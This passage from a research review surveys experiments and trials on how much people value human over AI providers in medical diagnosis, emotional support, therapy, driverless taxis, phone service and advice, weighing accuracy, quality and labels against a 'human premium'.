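However, a feature's importance in these experiments depends on how widely the researchers vary it. In one Chinese experiment, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. The highest price the review reports for one percentage point of accuracy is $0.26. At that price, going from 60% to 100% is worth $10.40, which could easily make accuracy the most important feature. A more realistic 5-point advantage for an AI over a doctor is worth only $1.30.

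Higher accuracy may not make up for the missing human. In another experiment in the review, Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay $3.25 to have a physician work with an AI instead of the AI working alone. If they valued accuracy at $0.26 a point, the AI alone would have to be 12.5 points more accurate than the AI with the physician. At $0.08 a point, the lowest value in the review, it would have to be about 41 points more accurate. The accuracy values come from other patients, so these thresholds are only illustrative. In Australia, members of the public would pay $79 to have AI in radiotherapy assist staff instead of acting autonomously.

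Three of the experiments concerned mental health. Australians considering apps for diagnosing and managing depression cared most about effectiveness and least about privacy. Germans choosing between mental health apps cared most about the type of interaction. South Koreans choosing a mental health chatbot cared most about cost, but would pay $2.31 a month for it to show emotion in its face and replies. They would pay only about $0.63 for it to look human instead of like a robot. Some of what people want from a human listener may therefore be warmth, which software can imitate. However, these amounts do not show what anyone would pay to replace the chatbot with a therapist.

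### Whether greater accuracy overcomes resistance to medical AI

Some later papers cite a 2019 series of experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge as proof that patients resist medical AI even when it is more accurate. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) summarises the experiments. When accuracy was equal, participants were less willing to use an AI provider than a human one. They would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than to switch the other way.

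The researchers traced much of this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is different about one's own case. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, or when a human doctor kept the final decision. If patients doubt that an average accuracy rate applies to them, some of the apparent premium for a human reflects a belief about quality. The same may be true of the $67 to $158 in Hong Kong, since those respondents also had to decide whether to believe the accuracy figures.

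Three of the experiments made the AI more accurate than the human. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (human) to 7 (AI), where 4 meant indifference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the results in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*.

| Service | Average rating, AI somewhat better | Average rating, AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
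| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, and Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that chance is unlikely to explain any of them. On average, then, participants preferred the better AI to the worse human. They favoured the better provider even more strongly when both providers were human, so being an AI counted against a provider. But the difference in accuracy affected the ratings two to three times as much as the difference between human and AI.

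In their reply, Longoni and colleagues agreed that a large enough advantage in performance can win people over, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed to another of their experiments, in which participants chose between providers with accuracy of 81%, 84% or 87% and prices of $20, $40 or $60. Being a robot lowered a provider's value by 29.78 on average, and the value for accuracy was 26.54, but the published table does not give the unit for accuracy. If 26.54 is the value of going from 81% to 87%, a robot would need to be about 7 points more accurate than a human to make up the difference (29.78 ÷ 26.54 × 6). If it is the value of a single point, the robot would need an advantage of only about 1 point. The first reading fits the researchers' description of accuracy as slightly less important than the type of provider.

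Participants also differed widely in the value they put on a robot provider. The standard deviation was 52, compared with an average penalty of about 30. If those values followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the robot at the same accuracy and price.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* that averages like these can't settle whether an AI's accuracy can make up for its not being human. Each participant saw only some of the 18 possible combinations, and the researchers did not directly compare preferences for a more accurate AI and a less accurate human. The objection applies to discrete choice experiments in general. The model above adds and subtracts values, so it produces a finite threshold even for someone who would never choose an AI. To find categorical refusals, researchers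 have to count the people who keep choosing the human when the AI is far better and far cheaper.

### Capability and personalisation

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled more than 160 studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans, with over 80,000 participants in total. Raters judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for treating people as individuals. People tended to prefer AI only if it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need personalisation. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says people are averse to AI when either condition is not met.

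On this account, better quality should change people's minds about taxis, since a safe ride is much the same for every passenger, and about routine phone calls, such as checking a balance. Therapy and much of nursing need personalisation, so people would still prefer humans even if AI became more capable. But Longoni and colleagues' participants preferred the more accurate AI for skin cancer screening and even for surgery, where patients might well want individual treatment. The two results are easier to reconcile if personalisation is a kind of quality. An AI that convinced patients it understood their case could then meet the second condition too.

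The coders' ratings are a weakness of the study. A coder who dislikes the idea of AI therapists may rate AI as incapable of therapy for that reason, and the ratings could then partly measure the aversion they are supposed to explain. The tasks also differ across the studies in many ways besides capability and personalisation.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often a product of how researchers study it. The average can be small even when resistance is strong in a few fields, as Friis and Riley found for clergy and therapists.

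### How safe a driverless car has to be

Researchers studying driving have mostly asked people how safe a self-driving car must be, without mentioning price. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they found different levels of traffic risk acceptable, in scenarios with either self-driving or human-driven cars. They compared the levels of risk that equal shares of people accepted for the two kinds of car, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about one-hundredth that of current traffic.

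In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a ride from a company like Uber would have to be for them to accept it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. In a later study, from 2018, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of US drivers, but they also wanted a human driver to be safer than 68%.

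Most of the demand for safety therefore had nothing to do with AI. People also can't be applying this standard in real life, because they get into taxis without knowing how their driver ranks. Survey respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up, and someone who ignores their own minimum with human drivers may ignore it with robotaxis too. The 11-point gap between the two answers is a better measure of resistance to AI than the 79%.

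Shariff and colleagues also found that people who thought they drove well demanded more safety from self-driving cars. The typical respondent in a national sample claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. Comparing the car with one's own driving makes sense for somebody deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, but less sense for a taxi passenger, who won't be driving in either case. When the researchers explained that most people overrate their own driving, participants lowered their self-ratings by 12 points and demanded less safety from human drivers, but hardly changed what they demanded of self-driving cars.

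A few people wanted a self-driving car more than a human driver, so their human premium is presumably negative. In one sample, 19 of 449 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the least safe drivers in the country, while only 1 of 447 would have accepted a human driver that unsafe.

Newer British figures suggest lower thresholds. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, describes a survey of 1,000 people that DG Cities, a consultancy, ran in December 2024. Only 3.7% said they would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a "competent and careful human driver", the UK government's benchmark. The share was 36.8% for an equally safe vehicle, 56.5% for a slightly safer one, and about 75% for a much safer one. If people answered consistently, about a fifth need the vehicle to be slightly safer than a careful human, and nearly another fifth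 need it to be much safer. The remaining quarter might refuse any automated vehicle, or might need a lower fare. However, DG Cities asked only whether people would use such a vehicle, not whether they would choose it over a taxi with a driver.

In a March 2026 poll, most US consumers who picked a taxi chose a human driver over a robotaxi, even when told to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe". *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the market research group Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 people, of whom 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% the human-driven taxi. When the robotaxi was also $5 cheaper, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver.

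A perfectly safe car should have a clear advantage in *b* over any human driver, so the result would be strong evidence of a human premium if respondents took the scenario at face value. The discount moved about 7% of the sample to the robotaxi. For these people, the premium exceeded the value they put on the robotaxi's advantages by less than $5. For the 48%, on the same assumption, the difference was at least $5. But many of them probably didn't take the scenario at face value, because nobody has ever seen a car that cannot crash. They may have judged a "fairly safe" car instead of a "100 percent safe" one.

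One in three respondents said they would not ride in a robotaxi for any amount of money. This is the most direct evidence of categorical refusal for any of the four services, but it probably overstates how common refusal is among taxi customers. Throughout the poll, a third or more of respondents said they used neither taxis nor ride-hailing and had no plans to. Some of those who refused at any price may have had no use for a taxi, with or without a human driver.

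People's thresholds also depend on how dangerous they think human drivers are. In the DG Cities survey, 92% of respondents underestimated the number of people killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. If people think the roads are fairly safe, they will see little to gain from a safer car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) points out that researchers have focused on how risky people think the machines are and neglected how risky people think other drivers are. It cites an earlier finding that pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more from drivers' mistakes, view self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers do.

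DG Cities also found in February 2025 that support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. So a modest safety gain can make people much more willing to allow the cars, even if, as in Shariff and colleagues' study, few would ride in one for that reason.

### How often a phone agent has to solve the problem

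Quality is easier to describe for phone service, because callers mainly want their problem solved. In a survey of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, a company that sells AI customer service agents, 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten (Tangermann, 2026, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*). In the same survey, 13.6% trusted AI to handle complex requests today, and 30.4% did not trust it at all.

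These answers suggest that most callers have a quality threshold that current systems don't meet. But Parloa profits if companies believe that customers will accept a good enough AI. The 85% also includes people who were only "somewhat likely", and the question did not include the option of a human who was equally good or immediately available. Respondents may have been comparing the AI with today's automated menus. The difference between the 13.6% and the 85% also overstates how far quality would change people's minds, because the 13.6% is for complex requests and the 85% is for whatever problem a person had in mind.

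Callers care about time as well as the rate of success. Suppose that reaching a human takes 20 minutes on hold, and the human then solves the problem in 10. An AI answers at once and takes 5 minutes, and if it fails, the caller joins the queue for a human. If the AI solves nine problems in ten, the average call takes 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes instead of 30. Even if it solves only one in four, the average is 27.5 minutes, so a caller who cared only about time would still try the AI first. But if the AI takes 15 minutes instead of 5, it has to solve more than half of the problems to save time.

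Some of the hostility to phone bots may come from getting stuck with one. In Parloa's survey, 25.9% of respondents named a bot that doesn't understand them as their worst frustration with customer service, slightly more than the 22.8% who named long hold times. More than half would give up on an automated system after three minutes.

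## Laboratory experiments that hide, reveal or offer a choice of provider

In a laboratory experiment, participants can judge the AI's quality for themselves instead of imagining it, as they must when they answer a hypothetical question. The researcher gives them something made by an AI or a person and controls what they know about its origin. Most of these experiments concern emotional support, which researchers can deliver as text with a true label, a false label or none. The results apply most directly to therapy. They are weaker evidence about nurses and phone agents, and almost no evidence about drivers.

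### The same words under different labels

A label effect is the change in people's ratings or outcomes when they believe that the same service comes from an AI rather than a human. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a sympathetic reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the other participants did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect appeared with short and long replies, after different delays and with several language models.

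In one of the studies, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen rating of a "human" reply would be higher than one of an "AI" reply about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), a Stanford doctoral student, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* and found a larger effect of 0.47 standard deviations. The average rating was 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label, so people who thought a machine had written the reply still rated it highly.

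The label's effect depends on the kind of empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person and wanting to help). Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that Rubin and colleagues also had the AI write replies that emphasised one kind at a time. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern scored higher when participants believed a person had written them, while replies that showed understanding scored almost the same under either label. Zhao's replication also found that the label made no significant difference to ratings of cognitive empathy.

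A reader can judge from the words alone whether the writer has understood the problem. But "I feel your sadness" is a claim about the writer, and most people presumably think it is false when the writer is a machine. Since the words are the same under both labels, the difference in ratings is a human premium, measured in points instead of money. This suggests that in therapy the premium is small when a client wants an explanation or an exercise, and larger when the client wants somebody to care.

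A human provider can also lose this premium if people suspect the use of AI. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who were told the writer was human but suspected the writer had used AI gave lower ratings. Zhao did not find a significant effect of such suspicion, but used a much smaller sample. If the effect is real, a therapist who answers clients by text may have to convince them that no AI wrote the message.

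Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. According to Nautilus's report of a conference talk by Anat Perry, one of the researchers, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while 60% wanted the chatbot's immediate reply. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes the wait as days or weeks. "Up to two years" may mean only that two years was the longest wait on offer. Few people would expect an online study to send them a reply two years later, so answers about the longest waits were in effect hypothetical.

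The reasons people gave are more informative than the two-year wait. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who took the AI's reply mostly wanted it quickly or were curious. Some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read about their experience, even without a reply. Better AI writing could not win over someone who wants another person to know what happened to them. Someone with that wish could refuse AI categorically without being mistaken about what it can do.

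### When the label matters less than the text

Rubin and colleagues kept the text constant, so their results can't show whether better writing makes up for the AI label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied both the text and the label. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five pieces on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written the advice.

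| What participants rated | True author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Overall quality | AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Emotional empathy | Human | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Emotional empathy | AI | 3.34 | 3.23 |

When the labels were true, as they usually are outside the laboratory, the AI's advice still scored higher than the human advice for quality (3.91 against 3.64). It scored lower for emotional empathy, which is the participants' impression that the author had felt something similar (3.23 against 3.46).

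Festor and colleagues concluded that the label had no significant effect, which they saw as a challenge to earlier findings. However, the AI label lowered the average score on all four of their measures, for both human and AI advice. They counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01, and the p-value for overall quality was 0.038. Almost a third of participants could not recall their instructions afterwards and were excluded, so many had apparently paid little attention to the label.

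The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. The AI label then lowered ratings of quality by 0.31 points and of emotional empathy by 0.33, both significant differences. Its effects on cognitive and motivational empathy did not pass the strict test. Participants rated the AI's advice 0.59 points higher for quality than the human advice, so the actual author affected quality ratings about twice as much as the label did.

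The label effect was likely to be smaller here than in Rubin and colleagues' studies because participants were judging advice about someone else's relationship, so they had less need of a person who cared about them. Festor and colleagues had also chosen the texts that earlier readers thought most human, which removed some of the mannerisms that people dislike in AI writing.

Other studies also show that AI can stay ahead when its replies are correctly labelled. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to someone else's experience. They preferred the AI's replies to those of trained crisis responders, and rated the AI as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each reply. Shi and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that AI's short empathic replies score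 0.55 standard deviations higher than human ones, mostly from studies that did not reveal the author. Subtracting a label effect of 0.34 would leave the AI ahead by about 0.2, but this is a rough calculation because the two figures come from different studies.

These ratings came from online volunteers, many of whom had no pressing need for help. Researchers have also misstated who wrote the feedback in a trial with patients, who have more at stake.

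### Choosing a human reply and liking the AI's better

People can rate AI highly and still not choose it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In each round, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and picked a deck. They then read and rated a reply that really came from that source. Both sources replied immediately and were free, so the price saving, *s*, was zero.

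In three studies of this kind, participants chose the human in 57%, 58% and 62% of rounds. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should reply to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. Starting about eight hours later, they received replies to up to two of the situations, and they again rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.26 points.

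Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". If the empathy ratings measured everything people wanted from a reply, freely choosing the human would mean the human premium, *h*, was greater than the AI's quality advantage, *b*. But the ratings probably leave something out. The researchers also asked whether participants felt connected to the writer and whether the reply felt authentic, and the AI did not reliably do better than good human writers on these measures. Choosing a human for the sake of connection is not paradoxical if people get more of it that way.

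Another weakness of the comparison is that participants rated an AI's reply only if they had asked for one. Someone might pick the AI for practical encouragement and the human for comfort, and be pleased with each. If so, the AI's high ratings reflect only the occasions when people chose it, and it might have done worse on the others.

The quality of the replies seems to have had little influence on which deck people picked. The AI's advantage in empathy fell from 0.83 points in the second study, where student assistants wrote the human replies, to 0.18 in the third, where selected writers, including crisis responders, wrote them. The share of choices that went to humans rose only from 58% to 62%. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different situations and participants could learn about quality only by trying each deck, but it suggests that a modest improvement in the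 AI's writing would not have changed many choices.

However, there is little sign of outright refusal. In the second study, 69% of participants chose the human in most rounds and 16% chose the AI in most rounds. If every participant had picked the human with a probability of 58% in each round, those shares would have been about 68% and 18%. The participants therefore looked like people who shared a mild preference for the human and wanted to see both decks. In the fourth study, 119 of the 140 people who returned had asked for each source at least once, so at most 15% always wanted the same one. But choosing the source of a free reply in an experiment is a small commitment, and someone who tries the AI deck once may still refuse an AI therapist.

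Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies. Some critics of artificial empathy argue that human sympathy is valuable because it demands something of the giver. Replies that seemed to take more effort were rated higher, and this link was stronger for human replies in two of the three studies that tested this. But the average human reply did not seem to have taken much effort. A therapist who gives a client full attention may therefore still have an advantage over AI that a hurried therapist does not.

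### Getting the partner one did not choose

Shi and colleagues studied people's choice of partner separately from their experience of talking to one. Most participants wanted to talk to an AI, but in two of the three studies the researchers then assigned partners at random for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

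Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it rated their enjoyment 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, their satisfaction 1.22 points higher and their wish to continue 1.15 points higher. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI scored significantly higher only on satisfaction, by about half a point. This supports the suspicion that Wenger and colleagues' ratings partly reflected who had asked for an AI.

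The human listeners were other participants, not professionals. They had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive, but they wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote 57. People who had wanted a human still rated the two similarly for empathy. Either the extra words added little for them, or their disappointment at getting an AI cancelled the benefit. A trained therapist would presumably have scored higher than these listeners, so the experiment does not show that an AI is better than a therapist, even for people who want an AI.

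After the conversation, 70.1% of participants who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that choices are path-dependent, meaning that people become more likely to choose the kind of partner they happened to get before. They stress the risk that people who have emotional conversations with AI without planning to will turn away from other people.

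But most of the change in preference in this experiment was towards humans. The share wanting an AI rose only from 68% to 70% among participants assigned to the AI, and fell from 62% to 46% among those assigned to a human. The wording of the human option changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", and everyone had a conversation, so we can't be sure what the shares would have been without one. Still, five minutes with a stranger evidently made talking to one more attractive.

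A probable reason is that strangers were less judgemental than participants had feared. After talking to a human, participants' ratings of how nonjudgemental humans are rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a corresponding rise of 0.52 for AI. People who had wanted a human reported getting 0.69 points less emotional support from one than they had expected, while the AI exceeded expectations on support by about a point. Some of the initial preference for AI therefore came from underestimating how nonjudgemental people would be, and some of the preference for humans came from expecting more support than an untrained stranger could give.

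### A month of daily conversations

A single conversation may have only a brief effect. Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They worked with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversation data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both to talk to about personal issues.

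| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Preferences changed among people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot but hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics, so daily use alone was not enough to change them. Because the topics were assigned at random, the conversations themselves probably caused the difference. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to want an AI at the end, but this is only a correlation. Those who were already starting to like the chatbot may have told it more and so received more validation.

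The fall from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group is evidence of substitution, at least in what people want. If AI had only become an extra source of support, that share would have stayed the same. Still, after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people would choose a human than an AI. The researchers did not observe whether participants talked to friends or therapists less. They also excluded most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, largely for missing tasks or surveys. People who dislike talking to a chatbot every day are the most likely to drop out, so the shift might have been smaller in the whole group.

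### Why the choices differ

In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, participants chose the human about 60% of the time, while about 70% of Shi and colleagues' participants chose the AI. These shares depend heavily on what the researchers offered.

| Experiment | Human alternative | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, imagined situations | One written reply from a student, online worker or crisis responder | 38–43% of choices |
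| Wenger and colleagues, own situations | One written reply from an online worker | 42% of choices |
| Shi and colleagues, recent emotional experience | Text conversation with another participant | 63–76% of people |
| Shi and colleagues, start of the 28-day study | Any human, online or in person | 25% of people (82% chose a human) |

Shi and colleagues suggest that the number of messages matters. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, the exchange ended after the human sent one reply. In a conversation, the other person can react, ask an awkward question or fall silent, so a participant has more reason to worry about being judged. This explanation is plausible, but neither team varied the number of messages within an experiment.

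In three of Wenger and colleagues' four studies, the situations were imaginary, so participants also had nothing to hide. That can't fully explain the preference for a human, because participants in the fourth study wrote to a stranger about their own lives and still mostly chose a human.

The 25% in the last row of the table is probably low because that question let participants think of a partner, a close friend or a therapist instead of a stranger. Both teams offered strangers, so this difference can't explain the gap between their results. A headline saying that most people prefer to confide in AI would be misleading if it left out the word "stranger". For therapy, the relevant comparison is somewhere between a stranger and a friend, because a therapist is a stranger at the first session but has training and a duty of confidentiality, and becomes familiar over time.

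Growing acceptance of AI probably does not explain the difference between the two sets of experiments. In Shi and colleagues' three studies, which ran from March 2025 to April 2026, the share of participants choosing AI fell from 75.5% to 69.6% and then to 63.2%. The participants came from different online panels, so this fall is not good evidence of declining acceptance either.

Fear of judgement more clearly separates participants who chose the AI from those who chose a human. Those who chose the AI thought it was almost as emotionally supportive as a human, but 1.93 points less judgemental on the seven-point scale. Those who chose a human saw no difference in how judgemental the two were, and thought humans were 2.24 points more supportive. In two of the studies, participants rated both partners before choosing, which may have brought judgement to mind, but the share choosing AI was highest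 in the third study, where they chose first.

People might have chosen for other reasons and used these beliefs as excuses. To show that fear of judgement causes the choice, a researcher has to vary the fear.

### When the details are embarrassing

In three experiments described by Vereckey (2026) in *Viewpoint*, Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang studied whether people prefer professional advice from a human or an AI. When the researchers described the two advisers as similarly competent, most participants preferred the human and were willing to pay more for one. The preference reversed when the client would have to reveal something embarrassing, such as frivolous credit card debt or malware from an adult website.

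Participants generally thought human advisers in finance, technology, medicine and careers were better than AI at solving their problem. Embarrassed clients were more likely to prefer an AI, even when they considered the human more competent. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports that people were willing to share information with a financial adviser about a medical emergency, but less willing if the trouble came from frivolous spending.

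Suppose a client would normally pay $20 extra for a human financial adviser, but would pay $35 to avoid confessing a gambling debt to another person. For advice about the debt, *h* is 20 − 35 = −15, so the client will choose the AI at the same price even if its advice is worth $10 less. The client's premium for a human is positive for one problem and negative for another, even though their opinion of AI's competence hasn't changed.

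Fear of being judged also affects quality, because an adviser can only help with what the client reveals. An AI that gives slightly worse advice on the full story may be more useful than an excellent human who hears half of it. This could matter a great deal in therapy, where clients talk about things they are ashamed of. On the other hand, a good therapist can show a client that another person knows the worst about them and does not recoil. Shi and colleagues' participants learned something like this in five minutes with a stranger, but people who use an AI to avoid embarrassment miss that lesson.

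Quality mattered in these experiments as well. Participants preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent than the human, so for most of them, greater competence could outweigh the preference for a human. But the researchers only described the advisers, so the result depends on participants believing the descriptions.

### Games that an AI designed alone

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants bought computer games with real money, and the premium for human work was close to zero. The experiment had three studies, 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 games. Human producers started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. A language model did the same job with a single instruction and no chance to test the result. Buyers then said how much they would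 pay to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human producers' games. They rated professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators above amateurs, but rated the AI above the professionals. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Producers had expected to win but changed their minds after reading the AI's idea.

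The labels made no difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even though buyers paid attention to them and could not tell the AI's games from the human ones without them. Buyers with labels correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games. Buyers without labels put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. In one version, the researchers also told buyers that their money would go to the human producer, and that made no difference either.

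The estimated premium of 0.8 cents is imprecise. The published p-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from about −5 to +7 cents, and 7 cents would be almost a fifth of the 37 cents that a human-designed game fetched. For the "human" games, a person typed three instructions and an AI wrote all the code, so buyers who care about human work may have seen little reason to pay extra.

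Emotional support might carry a larger human premium than a game because the other party's attention is part of what a person wants from a sympathetic conversation. A grieving person who learns that nobody read their message has lost something they thought they had received. A game is finished before the buyer sees it, and the buyer reveals nothing to the designer and does not need the designer to understand or care, so the game is just as fun if the buyer learns that an AI designed it.

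By this reasoning, some parts of a service resemble products. A correct account balance over the phone, or a clear explanation of a test result, is worth the same whoever supplies it. Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label hardly affects cognitive empathy is consistent with this. A nurse's reassurance before an operation is more like the sympathetic reply, because the patient cares whether the nurse is concerned. A mechanical service can also be personal in a way that reduces the extra value people place on a human provider, as it is for the embarrassed client.

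Most of Shi and colleagues' participants wanted to share a recent emotional experience with an AI, although the meta-analysis that MIT Sloan (2025) describes would lead us to expect people to want a human for such a personal task. When a task is personal, people seem more likely to choose a human they trust and less likely to choose one who might judge them.

Buyers in the games experiment stood to lose their own money, whereas participants in Rubin and colleagues' empathy experiments could mark down an AI's reply without losing any. Some of the label's effect on ratings of sympathetic replies might therefore disappear if people had to pay for them. An experiment could test this by selling the same reply under both labels with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with games, and measuring how much more people would pay for the reply labelled as human.

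## Clinical trials of AI against human therapists and coaches

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to treatments, follow them for weeks or months and measure their health. Survey respondents, by contrast, imagine how good an AI therapist would be, and participants in most laboratory experiments rate a few messages. Trial results help estimate *b*, the AI's quality advantage, and show whether patients assigned to an AI start and continue treatment.

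### Weekly feedback for people with social anxiety

One trial varied both whether an AI or a human therapist wrote patients' feedback and which of the two the patients were told had written it. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) enrolled 263 adults with a strong fear of social situations. Most of them took a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test their anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Four of the six groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote it and lied to the other half. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment.

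| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers said | Participants | Average guess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| Nobody (course alone) | – | 44 | – |
| Nobody (waiting list, no course yet) | – | 43 | – |

The guesses run from 0 (certain that an AI wrote the feedback) to 100 (certain that a human did).

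Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, and ten of them were psychology students in their last term of clinical training. OpenAI's language models wrote the AI feedback. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and never changed one, but users of an unsupervised chatbot don't have that safeguard.

The main measure was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Participants started at about 40. Among those who completed the final questionnaire, the average fell to 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. The main analysis, which also used the weekly scores of people who left early, estimated a human advantage of only 1.15 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.62 points in favour of the AI to 5.91 points in favour of the humans.

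Hlynsson and colleagues tried to show that the AI's feedback was noninferior to the therapists', meaning worse by no more than a margin set in advance, in this case 3.32 points. They could not show this, because the data are compatible with a human advantage of up to 5.91 points. The trial stopped early with little more than half of the 480 participants it needed, so this result doesn't mean the AI was worse. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that the AI was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than the margin. When they counted only people who finished, the human advantage was 3.12 points, just under the margin. The AI's feedback was probably about as good as the therapists', but a modest human advantage is quite possible.

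The same participants can be regrouped by what the researchers told them. The table also covers the therapeutic alliance (the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment).

| Measure | AI feedback compared with human feedback | "AI" label compared with "human" label |
|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety | 1.15 points worse (3.62 better to 5.91 worse) | 0.73 points better (5.52 better to 4.06 worse) |
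| Alliance | No significant difference | 0.65 points lower (2.86 lower to 1.57 higher) |
| Negative effects reported per person | 4.4 against 3.7 | 3.9 against 4.2 |
| Answered the final questions | 48 of 88 against 48 of 88 | 46 of 87 against 46 of 89 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Almost half of the participants had stopped answering by the end, but participants were no more likely to stop if an AI wrote their feedback or if they had been led to expect that it would. (The last row counts final symptom questionnaires in the first column and final guesses about the writer in the second.) Continuing to answer is a sign that people stayed involved, though stopping the questionnaires is not quite the same as abandoning the course.

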